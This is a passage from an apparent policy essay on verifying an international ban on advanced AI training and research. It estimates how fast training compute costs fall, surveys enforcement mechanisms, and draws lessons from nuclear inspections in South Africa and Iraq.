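Much more of the skill in AI survives in written form, however. Instructions for casting an explosive leave a lot to the worker's skill, and batches of material vary. Training code carries out the same steps on any suitable machine, so a violator who finds an old copy of the code and data can repeat most of what the original team did, including steps the violator doesn't understand.

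Practice is also easier to resume in AI than in nuclear weapons design. Nuclear designers checked their judgement against rare and expensive tests, while an AI researcher can learn a lot from experiments on a few chips. Practice also wouldn't stop completely under the MIRI draft, because engineers would keep running existing models and training small ones.

AI systems that do research weaken the argument further. In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. AI companies are now working to automate their own engineers and researchers, although Scher noted in June 2026 that humans were still important to the process. If a model can do the research, copying its weights also copies the skill, which doesn't fade with disuse. Eliminating the skill would then require destroying every copy of the weights.

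Automation helps inspectors in one way, because, as Scher points out, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about, and a small model may run on a consumer's computer.

### How fast the computing cost falls

Better training methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If they reduce it by a factor *r* every year, the cost after *t* years is

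*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost at the start. The time until the cost falls to some lower level *C* is therefore ln(*C*<sub>0</sub>/*C*) / ln *r*.

A capability that takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today requires 500 times the compute allowed by the strictest proposed ceiling, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Once the requirement falls to that ceiling, a hidden cluster far too small for satellites to find reliably could do the training within a year.

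The time this takes depends on *r*, and estimates of *r* vary widely. The standard figure is about 3, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covers models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the falling price of open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by MIRI's governance team, finds either 16 or about 60, depending on how the data are averaged.

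| Yearly gain (*r*) | Basis | Years from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 6 | Twice that rate, for comparison | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.7 |
| 16 | MIRI post, median | 2.2 |
| 60 | MIRI post, weighted average | 1.5 |

At any of these rates, an authority that set its ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have less than six years before a training run within that limit could produce the capability, unless it also slowed the improvement of methods.

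### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues focused on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. The MIRI post also includes gains from post-training, the later stage that trains a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Developers improved post-training a great deal between 2023 and 2025, the years the post covers.

The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on an index that averages ten widely used tests. For each score, it selects the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the computation required fell. These estimates vary widely, mostly because each line is fitted to only a few models. At one score the computation required fell by a factor of about 2 a year, and at another by a factor of nearly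 30,000.

One commenter objected that inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had inflated the result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker methods, so later models were bound to look efficient by comparison. When the post's author removed both models, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Newer models may also do well on public tests without being equally capable elsewhere, which is a harder doubt to resolve. Overall, the author expected a figure of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

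*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. The same objection applies to this comparison. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Llama may be an easy model to beat.

Even the commenter who criticised the post expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall quickly, though. In September 2025, the most efficient model at its level on the index had taken about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The commenter predicted that a year later somebody would match it with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, nearly thirteen times less. At that pace, the compute needed to match it would fall below the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in about six months.

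The estimates also measure different things. The MIRI post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the resources needed for a capability fall after somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown how to reach the capability, may be slower. Followers can use distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation.

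Rebuilding a lost capability is a form of catch-up, so the higher rates are relevant as long as a violator can get answers from a model that has the capability. If the authority had removed every such model, violators would have none to learn from and the lower rates would be a better guide, though violators would still know that the capability was achievable.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a reason to distrust all the high figures. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had grown 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. The author suspects that better data explains much of the improvement and that some new methods save more computation in large runs than in small ones. He gives an 80% chance that the yearly gain is between 2x and 50x, and calls the existing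 evidence "pretty shoddy".

### What researchers can discover on a few chips

A ban on research would be meant to lower *r* directly. Limits on computing might lower it somewhat even without a ban, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computation such testing has taken. For each of 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett added up the computation in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

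About half of the innovations would have been possible on fewer than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more total computation than GPT-2's training took, which Scher estimates at around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can do this much computation in less than four days.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed on a machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. All the training runs in the original paper used a total of 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which would take a single H100 a little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training runs. Some of these computed exactly the same result faster, so their inventors only had to check the speed.

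The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, but half of these innovations needed eight or fewer. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed an innovation in large models, so the true totals were higher. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less computation. Among innovations that needed training runs, the computation used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would then hinder more of the research.

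#### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that modern methods have a smaller advantage in small training runs, which is a further obstacle for a researcher with few chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI describes, they trained Transformers and an older kind of model, the LSTM, at several sizes and compared how much computation each needed for the same performance. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup>, modern methods would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as older ones. Most of that projected gain comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

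The largest of these experiments used 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the figure of 20,000 assumes that the trend holds across another five orders of magnitude. If it does, Barnett's result is less alarming, because a covert group could invent something as important as the Transformer on eight chips and see only a modest improvement. The group couldn't distinguish it from the many ideas that stop working in larger models without testing it on a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

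The cost formula would also have to change, because it assumes the same yearly gain at every scale. If the best methods save less in small runs, *r* will shrink as the cost nears the ceiling, so the cost will take longer to fall to the ceiling than the table suggests.

But this obstacle affects only new methods. Researchers already know that the Transformer works at scale, and someone rebuilding a capability from the 2020s could use whatever methods developers had published or leaked by then. A research ban can stop the cost from falling further but can't return it to what it was before those methods existed.

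### Who would break a research ban

Scher examines how governments could verify such a ban and considers three kinds of violator:

- a secret state project, with good security and perhaps hidden data centres;
- an established AI company that the authority knows about and that generally obeys the law;
- a rogue academic or small group with few resources, who would make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

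He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Most are familiar from policing, intelligence work or the regulation of other industries.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small, loyal team may leave few traces |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans | Groups that never declare themselves |
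| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Hidden chips |
| Keeping tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data | Whatever has already leaked |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most to people working for a government that might punish them.

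Automated checks seem most useful for established companies. An AI tool could scan a company's code and report to inspectors only that a certain program contains a new training algorithm, keeping the company's other secrets private. Another tool could look for signs that someone was using a model for forbidden research. Inspectors would need to know that all the code had been reviewed and that nobody could trick the reviewing AI, and Scher considers both difficult.

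He also favours reviewing the methods used in every training run on monitored chips. Someone who secretly discovered a better algorithm would want to try it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored, so reviewers could notice an unpublished method. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues supports this approach, since the most valuable discoveries would be the ones that most needed a large cluster. The approach fails if the violator both discovers the method and uses it on hidden chips.

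Secret data centres are therefore the hardest problem in Scher's analysis. The problem gets worse if AI systems learn to do research before an agreement starts, because a secret project that relied on copies of a model would have few employees who might reveal it. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research. He also leaves open which research to forbid, and some definitions of it would be much easier to enforce than others.

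### The cost to legitimate science

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or excessive surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research that nobody intended to restrict. The strictest measures would require scientists to work in secured rooms without personal devices, on computers that record their activity. Scientists would also have to submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing. Many computer scientists now share code publicly during a project, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop.

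Reviewers would also make mistakes, because it is hard to predict what research will lead to. A faster way to do a standard calculation could make both a hospital's diagnostic model cheaper to run and a forbidden model cheaper to train. Banning all such work would hold back medicine and engineering, but allowing it would let the cost of dangerous systems keep falling. The MIRI draft would restrict only methods that substantially help general-purpose systems, but most of the innovations on Barnett's list could also help narrower ones.

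Scher suggests safeguards against some of these dangers. Automated reviews could protect privacy by default and involve a person only when they flag a problem. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, so that neither the host government nor a rival would control them. These safeguards would protect individual researchers better than fields of research, because the authority would still decide what research to restrict.

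### How much time a ban could gain

Scher expects criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment to cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

If progress were proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would take ten years to produce the gains that researchers now make in one. With *r* at 3, the compute needed for a capability would fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds, and the decline from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 57 years instead of 5.7. With *r* at 60, it would take 15 years instead of 1.5. If effort fell to 1%, the decline would take about 150 years even with *r* at 60.

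Progress probably isn't proportional to effort. Many researchers now work on the same problems, so losing nine out of ten of them might reduce discoveries by much less than nine-tenths, especially if those who remained chose the most promising ideas. Even if research fell sharply on average worldwide, one determined state could continue it, and its scientists would have no reason to fear prosecution at home. And if AI systems can do the research, a violator with hidden chips could do more of it without recruiting anyone. Secrecy would hinder all these groups, since they couldn't build on one another's results as researchers do now.

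Delaying a ban would greatly reduce the time it could gain. If researchers worked at a tenth of their earlier pace under the ban, each year of ordinary progress before it began would reduce that time by ten years. With *r* at 3, a capability that required 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the ban began would stay above the ceiling for 57 years. If governments spent two more years negotiating before the ban, that would fall to 37 years.

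## Nuclear inspections and the disarmament of South Africa and Iraq

The difficulty of controlling a technology that people already know how to build predates AI. In early 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the State Department asked five consultants to design a system of international control. David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known scientist. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who supervised the work. It was the first detailed proposal for a global authority over a dangerous technology.

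### The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946) considered and rejected a ban on atomic bombs policed by inspectors. Countries mine uranium, process it and run reactors to produce nuclear power, and most of the same steps are needed to make bombs. Inspectors would therefore have had to watch every plant in the world and guess what its owner intended.

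The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own or control everything they considered dangerous. This included the supply of uranium and thorium ore, the plants that enrich uranium (concentrate the isotope uranium-235, which can sustain an explosion) and the reactors that make plutonium. States and companies could keep safer activities, such as research with small quantities. Any national enrichment plant would then break the agreement, whatever its owner intended. The authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that its staff would understand the technology at least as well as any violator. It would spread its plants among many countries so that a state that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

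The plan would give the authority ownership of mines and plants, but not of what people knew. Barnard and colleagues counted knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how, as part of the American monopoly, and acknowledged that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's bomb project. Because the authority would need that knowledge to do its job, they accepted that the plan would probably hasten the end of the monopoly, which they expected to disappear anyway.

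The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The consultants had left out punishment because action against a great power that broke the rules would probably mean war, whatever the treaty's terms. Baruch wanted violators to face swift and certain penalties, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a state accused of a violation.

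Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal that kept the veto. States would sign a convention against producing or using atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect, and punish violations under their own laws.

The two governments disagreed mainly about the order of the steps. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own bomb project. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could reliably check what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet leaders also expected to be outvoted in any authority without a veto. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without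 Soviet consent. The talks gradually ended, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from having the bomb.

MIRI's draft treaty on AI would give each of its two founders a veto, like the one the Soviet Union wanted to keep in its dispute with Baruch. That makes the treaty easier for both founders to sign, but it leaves the weakness that Baruch wanted to remove.

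### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

States eventually adopted a system similar to the one Lilienthal's group had rejected. The IAEA, founded in 1957, owns no mines or reactors. NPT members without nuclear weapons may run their own nuclear industries, provided they never build weapons and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. These materials are also fairly rare and give off detectable radiation. Each state reports where its material is and how much it has. Inspectors then visit to check the reports by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratories. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident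 seals show whether anyone has touched stored material.

The accounting rests on the fact that material doesn't appear or vanish. For any plant and period, the amount missing is

*M* = *B* + *I* − *O* − *E*

where *B* is the material in the plant at the beginning, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out and *E* is what remains at the end. If nobody has taken anything and all the measurements are perfect, *M* is zero.

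Measurements have errors, so the IAEA has to decide how large a loss matters. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state needs for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For less usable material, it is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Baker notes that critics consider these figures too high, and that a bomb might need between an eighth and a half as much.

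In a large plant, even a small percentage error in measurement can hide a significant quantity. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the total to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors at such a plant need cameras, seals and frequent measurements within the plant as well as the annual balance.

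The IAEA also sets goals for how soon it should detect a loss of nuclear material. It normally inspects the material closest to use in a weapon every month, and other material every three months or once a year. These intervals are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. The same idea applies to detecting a hidden AI project in time. Critics argue that the estimates are out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium faster, and the IAEA has added some short-notice inspections at enrichment plants.

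#### Choosing which containers to measure

For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity. Inspectors prepare for a thief taking a lot from a few containers or a little from many.

Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a state removes 8 kg by emptying four of them. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must check about 88 cans. A quick test is enough, because an empty can is easy to recognise. If the state instead removes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, a random sample of five has about a 92% chance of including one of them, but inspectors then need instruments precise enough to detect a 5% loss from a can. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors combine the two approaches, taking rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a smaller random sample.

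When the figures don't agree, the IAEA asks the state to explain, repeats the measurements or requests a special inspection. If it can't verify that the state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, even without proof that the state has diverted anything. Baker finds that in practice the IAEA seems to keep this step for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

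### The programme that inspectors missed in Iraq

All these methods apply to sites that a state has declared. Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The inspection agreements of the time, known as comprehensive safeguards agreements, had this gap by design. Baker lists the reasons experts give. Negotiators in the early 1970s assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear industry in secret. They saw no good way for the IAEA to search for hidden plants, and governments would not have let inspectors roam their territory. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved false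 in Iraq, and advances in technology undermined some of the others.

In response, states negotiated the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that supplements the older one. A state that adopts it must report on uranium mines, on factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth, because enrichment scatters tiny particles that show what kind of work took place. If the state can't provide access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby one or by other means.

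The protocol has two weaknesses. States generally don't regard it as an obligation under the NPT, so each can decide whether to adopt it. Inspectors also can visit a suspicious place only if something has drawn their attention to it. Baker concludes that the IAEA depends on national intelligence agencies for these tips, and that nothing else could replace them.

#### The record since then

As far as is publicly known, no state has acquired a nuclear weapon while it was a non-nuclear member of the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal first. Baker also finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. However, he counts seven states that pursued weapons while they were members, and inspections under the older safeguards agreements failed to reveal the secret plants of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

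The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it, and samples from three sites there contained unexplained uranium particles. The protocol's record over a few decades would also look good if most states with a protocol had nothing to hide. Any programme that stayed secret would be missing from that record.

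### What the IAEA says about undeclared material

Every year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about each state it inspects. The strongest is the "broader conclusion", which it can draw only for a state that has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. To draw it, the IAEA must find no indication that the state diverted declared material and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". It then concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For other states with comprehensive agreements, a favourable conclusion covers only declared nuclear material.

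In 2024, the IAEA applied its safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both kinds of agreement. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Baker reports similar numbers of such states for earlier years, 62 in 2019 and 60 in 2021. An evaluation can stay incomplete for years without the IAEA accusing the state of anything.

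The IAEA can have even less evidence about states with very little nuclear material. Some of these states have an old form of agreement that suspends their duty to send the IAEA an initial report on their material. In 2025 the IAEA warned that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion. The IAEA can also withhold assurance, as it did in 2025 when it said it could provide none about Iran's nuclear programme until Iran resolved the outstanding issues.

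Even the IAEA's strongest conclusion applies to only one year, and the agency has to draw it again the next. The 90–95% detection goal covers losses from declared stocks. Baker finds no comparably thorough process for discovering secret plants, so "no indication" of such plants is weaker evidence than a clean check of declared stocks. The conclusion also doesn't address whether a state still employs people who could design a bomb, because it concerns only nuclear material and activities. In the terms used earlier for AI, it supports the claim that a state complies today, but not a claim about what the state will do next.

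### South Africa opens its records

South Africa is the most successful case of a state proving that it had given up nuclear weapons it had built. Even in this case, the date when it started building them is uncertain. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology, cites an American intelligence report that gives 1973 and a statement by F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989 to 1994, that gives 1974.

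South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. It signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in September, and four days later the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear sites and material was complete. Inspectors began work in November. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the list did not mention the weapons programme, which de Klerk disclosed only in March 1993.

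President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had designed and built seven devices, though others count six because the last was unfinished. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, reports that the IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), which compares South Africa with Iraq and Libya, notes that South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with the former programme.

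#### Reconstructing twelve years of enrichment

The inspectors had to establish how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever produced. If the total was larger than the stock it declared, the difference might be enough for a hidden bomb.

All the uranium-235 fed into an enrichment plant ends up in either the enriched product or the waste, so inspectors who know how much is in the input and the waste can calculate how much is in the product. But there is so much waste that a small error in measuring its uranium-235 concentration greatly changes the result. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kg of uranium-235. If the waste averages 0.45% uranium-235, a plant making 90% enriched uranium should have about 262 kg of uranium-235 in its product. If the waste averages 0.50%, the figure is 212 kg. The 50 kg difference is twice the IAEA's significant quantity.

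The first calculations for South Africa left a discrepancy of this kind, because the enrichment plant seemed capable of producing more than the government had declared. In 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but it stressed that completeness is hard to verify in a country with a large, long-running nuclear programme. Von Baeckmann and colleagues describe how much the work depended on South African cooperation, which gave inspectors access to closed plants and old operating records. The records showed, for instance, that an unwanted chemical reaction in the process gas had stopped the enrichment plant for about two years from 1979. After allowing for such problems, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the plant's likely output was consistent with the declared stock.

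Inspectors also used records to trace the uranium from the dismantled weapons back into the declared stock. They watched workers make two underground test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They found no sign that any sensitive part of the programme remained usable.

According to *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, written while inspectors were in the country, South Africa claimed that it had already destroyed the drawings and computer software along with the weapons parts. Inspectors could confirm that the uranium was there, but not that nobody had kept a copy of a drawing. The people who had designed the bombs also still knew how they worked.

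Full assurance came much later than the first favourable findings. South Africa's Additional Protocol entered into force in 2002, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for the country in 2010, nineteen years after the first inspections, even though the government had strong reasons to cooperate for most of that time. South Africa also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons programs* points out that only the nuclear programme went through international verification.

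### Iraq destroys the evidence

Unlike South Africa, Iraq was ordered to disarm. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new commission, UNSCOM, dealt with the rest.

Iraq kept some of its weapons for about two months and then, by its own account, destroyed bombs, warheads, chemicals and biological agents in the summer of 1991 without any inspectors present, so that they would not "complicate matters and prolong the process". It also destroyed most of its records. Until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological programme and presented its main production plant as a civilian factory. After Hussein Kamal, the official in charge of weapons production, defected in August 1995, the government handed over boxes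 of documents from his chicken farm and revised its declarations.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. A successor commission, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, resumed inspections in November 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2003) summarised his reports over the following months as showing good cooperation on process but too little evidence of disarmament. In other words, Iraq gave inspectors access but could not document what had happened in 1991.

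#### Ten thousand litres of anthrax

On 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) grouped about a hundred open questions into 29 clusters. The anthrax cluster shows how inspectors reasoned without records.

Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax. UNSCOM estimated from the available equipment that Iraq could have made between 22,000 and 39,000 litres. Its estimate based on missing growth medium (the nutrients in which bacteria grow) was between 15,000 and 25,000 litres. UNMOVIC reported information that Iraq had possessed about 7,000 litres more biological agent than it admitted, probably all of it anthrax. Two plants could have produced that amount in the first half of January 1991, when Iraq claimed to have stopped production. They would have needed about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kg lost or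 stolen.

Iraq also claimed that it had kept its bulk anthrax at the Al Hakam factory during the war and destroyed it there in July and August 1991. Inspectors found live anthrax at the disposal site, but they couldn't tell from this how much Iraq had poured away, or when. UNMOVIC doubted the story because Iraq had ordered the removal of dangerous materials from such factories before the war, and it would have been strange to bring anthrax back in July, when inspectors might arrive at any moment. UNMOVIC's "strong presumption" was that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which might still exist.

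Other clusters had similar gaps. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's files listed more than 325 people from one establishment. UNMOVIC judged it impossible to verify the quantities of botulinum toxin, another biological agent, although any toxin left from 1991 would have lost its strength by then.

Inspectors dealt much more easily with weapons they could examine. Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown as far as 183 km in tests. Experts advising UNMOVIC confirmed that its range exceeded the permitted 150 km, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March.

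Inspectors had no comparable way to settle reports of secret laboratories. Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. Thousands of Iraqi trucks could have carried the equipment, and Iraq could have dismantled it before inspectors returned. The inspectors searched for underground factories with ground-penetrating radar and found none, but they could have missed a hidden entrance. Blix told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors (CNN transcript, 2003).

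#### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It had far more freedom than the UN inspectors because it could enter any building and question captured officials. Its main report, published in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had not resumed making chemical weapons. The team found old chemical shells and evidence that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but it did not find the stockpiles that governments had used to justify the war.

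The team judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological weapons agent in 1991 and 1992, but said it lacked the evidence to document complete destruction. Iraqi scientists told the team that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid of his reaction to tell inspectors.

UNMOVIC was right to doubt Iraq's account of its anthrax, but its presumption that Iraq had not destroyed the 10,000 litres was probably wrong. Inspectors can establish that a government is lying without finding out what actually happened. Because Iraq had hidden a real programme in the early 1990s, the inspectors had good reason to suspect that it was lying again to hide another stockpile.

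#### An absence that nobody could demonstrate

By 2003, UNMOVIC was asking Iraq either to present any remaining anthrax or to provide credible evidence of having destroyed it. If the anthrax was gone, Iraq had none to present, and without records it had little chance of providing such evidence. In February, Iraq proposed using advanced technology to examine the disposal site, but UNMOVIC doubted that this would settle the matter.

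A state that had destroyed its weapons without keeping records would have looked much the same to inspectors as one that had hidden both its weapons and its records, so a search that found nothing was little evidence of disarmament. If an observer thought it equally likely that Iraq had hidden weapons or had none, and gave inspectors a 20% chance of finding any that existed, such a search would have lowered the estimated probability of hidden weapons only from 50% to 44%, by the formula given at the start for hidden programmes.

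With more time, interviews and further documents might have filled some of the gaps. Four months of inspections was short compared with the nineteen years South Africa needed. But if nobody had weighed the anthrax before pouring it away, more time would not have produced a record of how much there was.

Cooperation explains only part of the contrast between South Africa and Iraq. Iraq also obstructed the nuclear inspectors in 1991, yet the IAEA reported in April 2003 that no nuclear disarmament issues had been left unresolved in December 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM found it much harder than the IAEA did to account for Iraq's past weapons. One likely reason is that nuclear material is scarce and large plants are needed to make it usable in weapons, whereas anthrax can be grown again from a small sample. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq still had the seed stock, equipment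 and skilled people to produce as much anthrax as before 1991. Even perfect proof of the earlier destruction would not have removed that ability. For this reason, one of the UN's published principles for Iraq was that monitoring would have to continue, to give long-term assurance that nobody was reviving the programmes.

### Chips can be counted like uranium, but weights can't

Baker uses the nuclear record to argue for qualified optimism about AI treaties. He finds that, with enough preparation, the main problems in verifying rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. States have shown rivals the locations of their nuclear bases and have let inspectors stand close to secret equipment. The preparation for AI includes developing secure ways to check what chips are doing, which was still unfinished when he wrote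 in 2023. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

In some ways, chips are easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors measure plutonium in a processing plant with some error, but they can count chips exactly and identify each by its serial number. Chip production is also concentrated in fewer companies than uranium production. But hidden chips are harder to detect than a hidden enrichment plant, which can release particles that inspectors collect on a cloth. Baker knows of no AI equivalent to these particles, so a search for undeclared clusters would rely even more on intelligence agencies.

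The comparison with South Africa's enrichment plant partly holds for computing. With complete records of a country's chips, inspectors could compare the computation the chips could have performed with the computation the declared work needed. As with uranium, a small error would matter, because a few per cent of the computing at a large site could exceed the strictest proposed ceiling.

Material accounting does not work for a finished model. It can detect missing nuclear material because anything taken out of a plant leaves less behind. Copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged, so finding every declared copy in place does not show whether there are others. There is also no useful equivalent of a significant quantity. The IAEA can tolerate the loss of a few grams of plutonium because nobody can make a bomb from them, but a single copy of a dangerous model provides the whole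 capability.

Training methods are even harder to eliminate, since people can remember them. Inspectors in South Africa faced the same problem with bomb designs, but could accept it because a designer can't build a bomb without uranium. A researcher who remembers a training method also needs chips, but the number required keeps falling as methods improve, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has a physical lower limit.

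Fujimoto and Benz also note that nuclear weapons developed over decades, so negotiators usually knew what they were trying to limit, whereas AI may change considerably during a single negotiation. Baker advises creating a limited inspection system early and giving it the authority to expand. The IAEA started with research reactors, later covered all declared plants, and gained wider powers to look for hidden ones after its experience in Iraq.

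That last improvement came after a failure that governments could recover from. Iraq had not completed a bomb by 1991, and inspectors could remove its weapon-usable uranium from the country. If an AI authority discovered a gap in its rules only after somebody had trained a forbidden model, it could close the gap for the next project but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model.

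## Chemical and biological weapons bans

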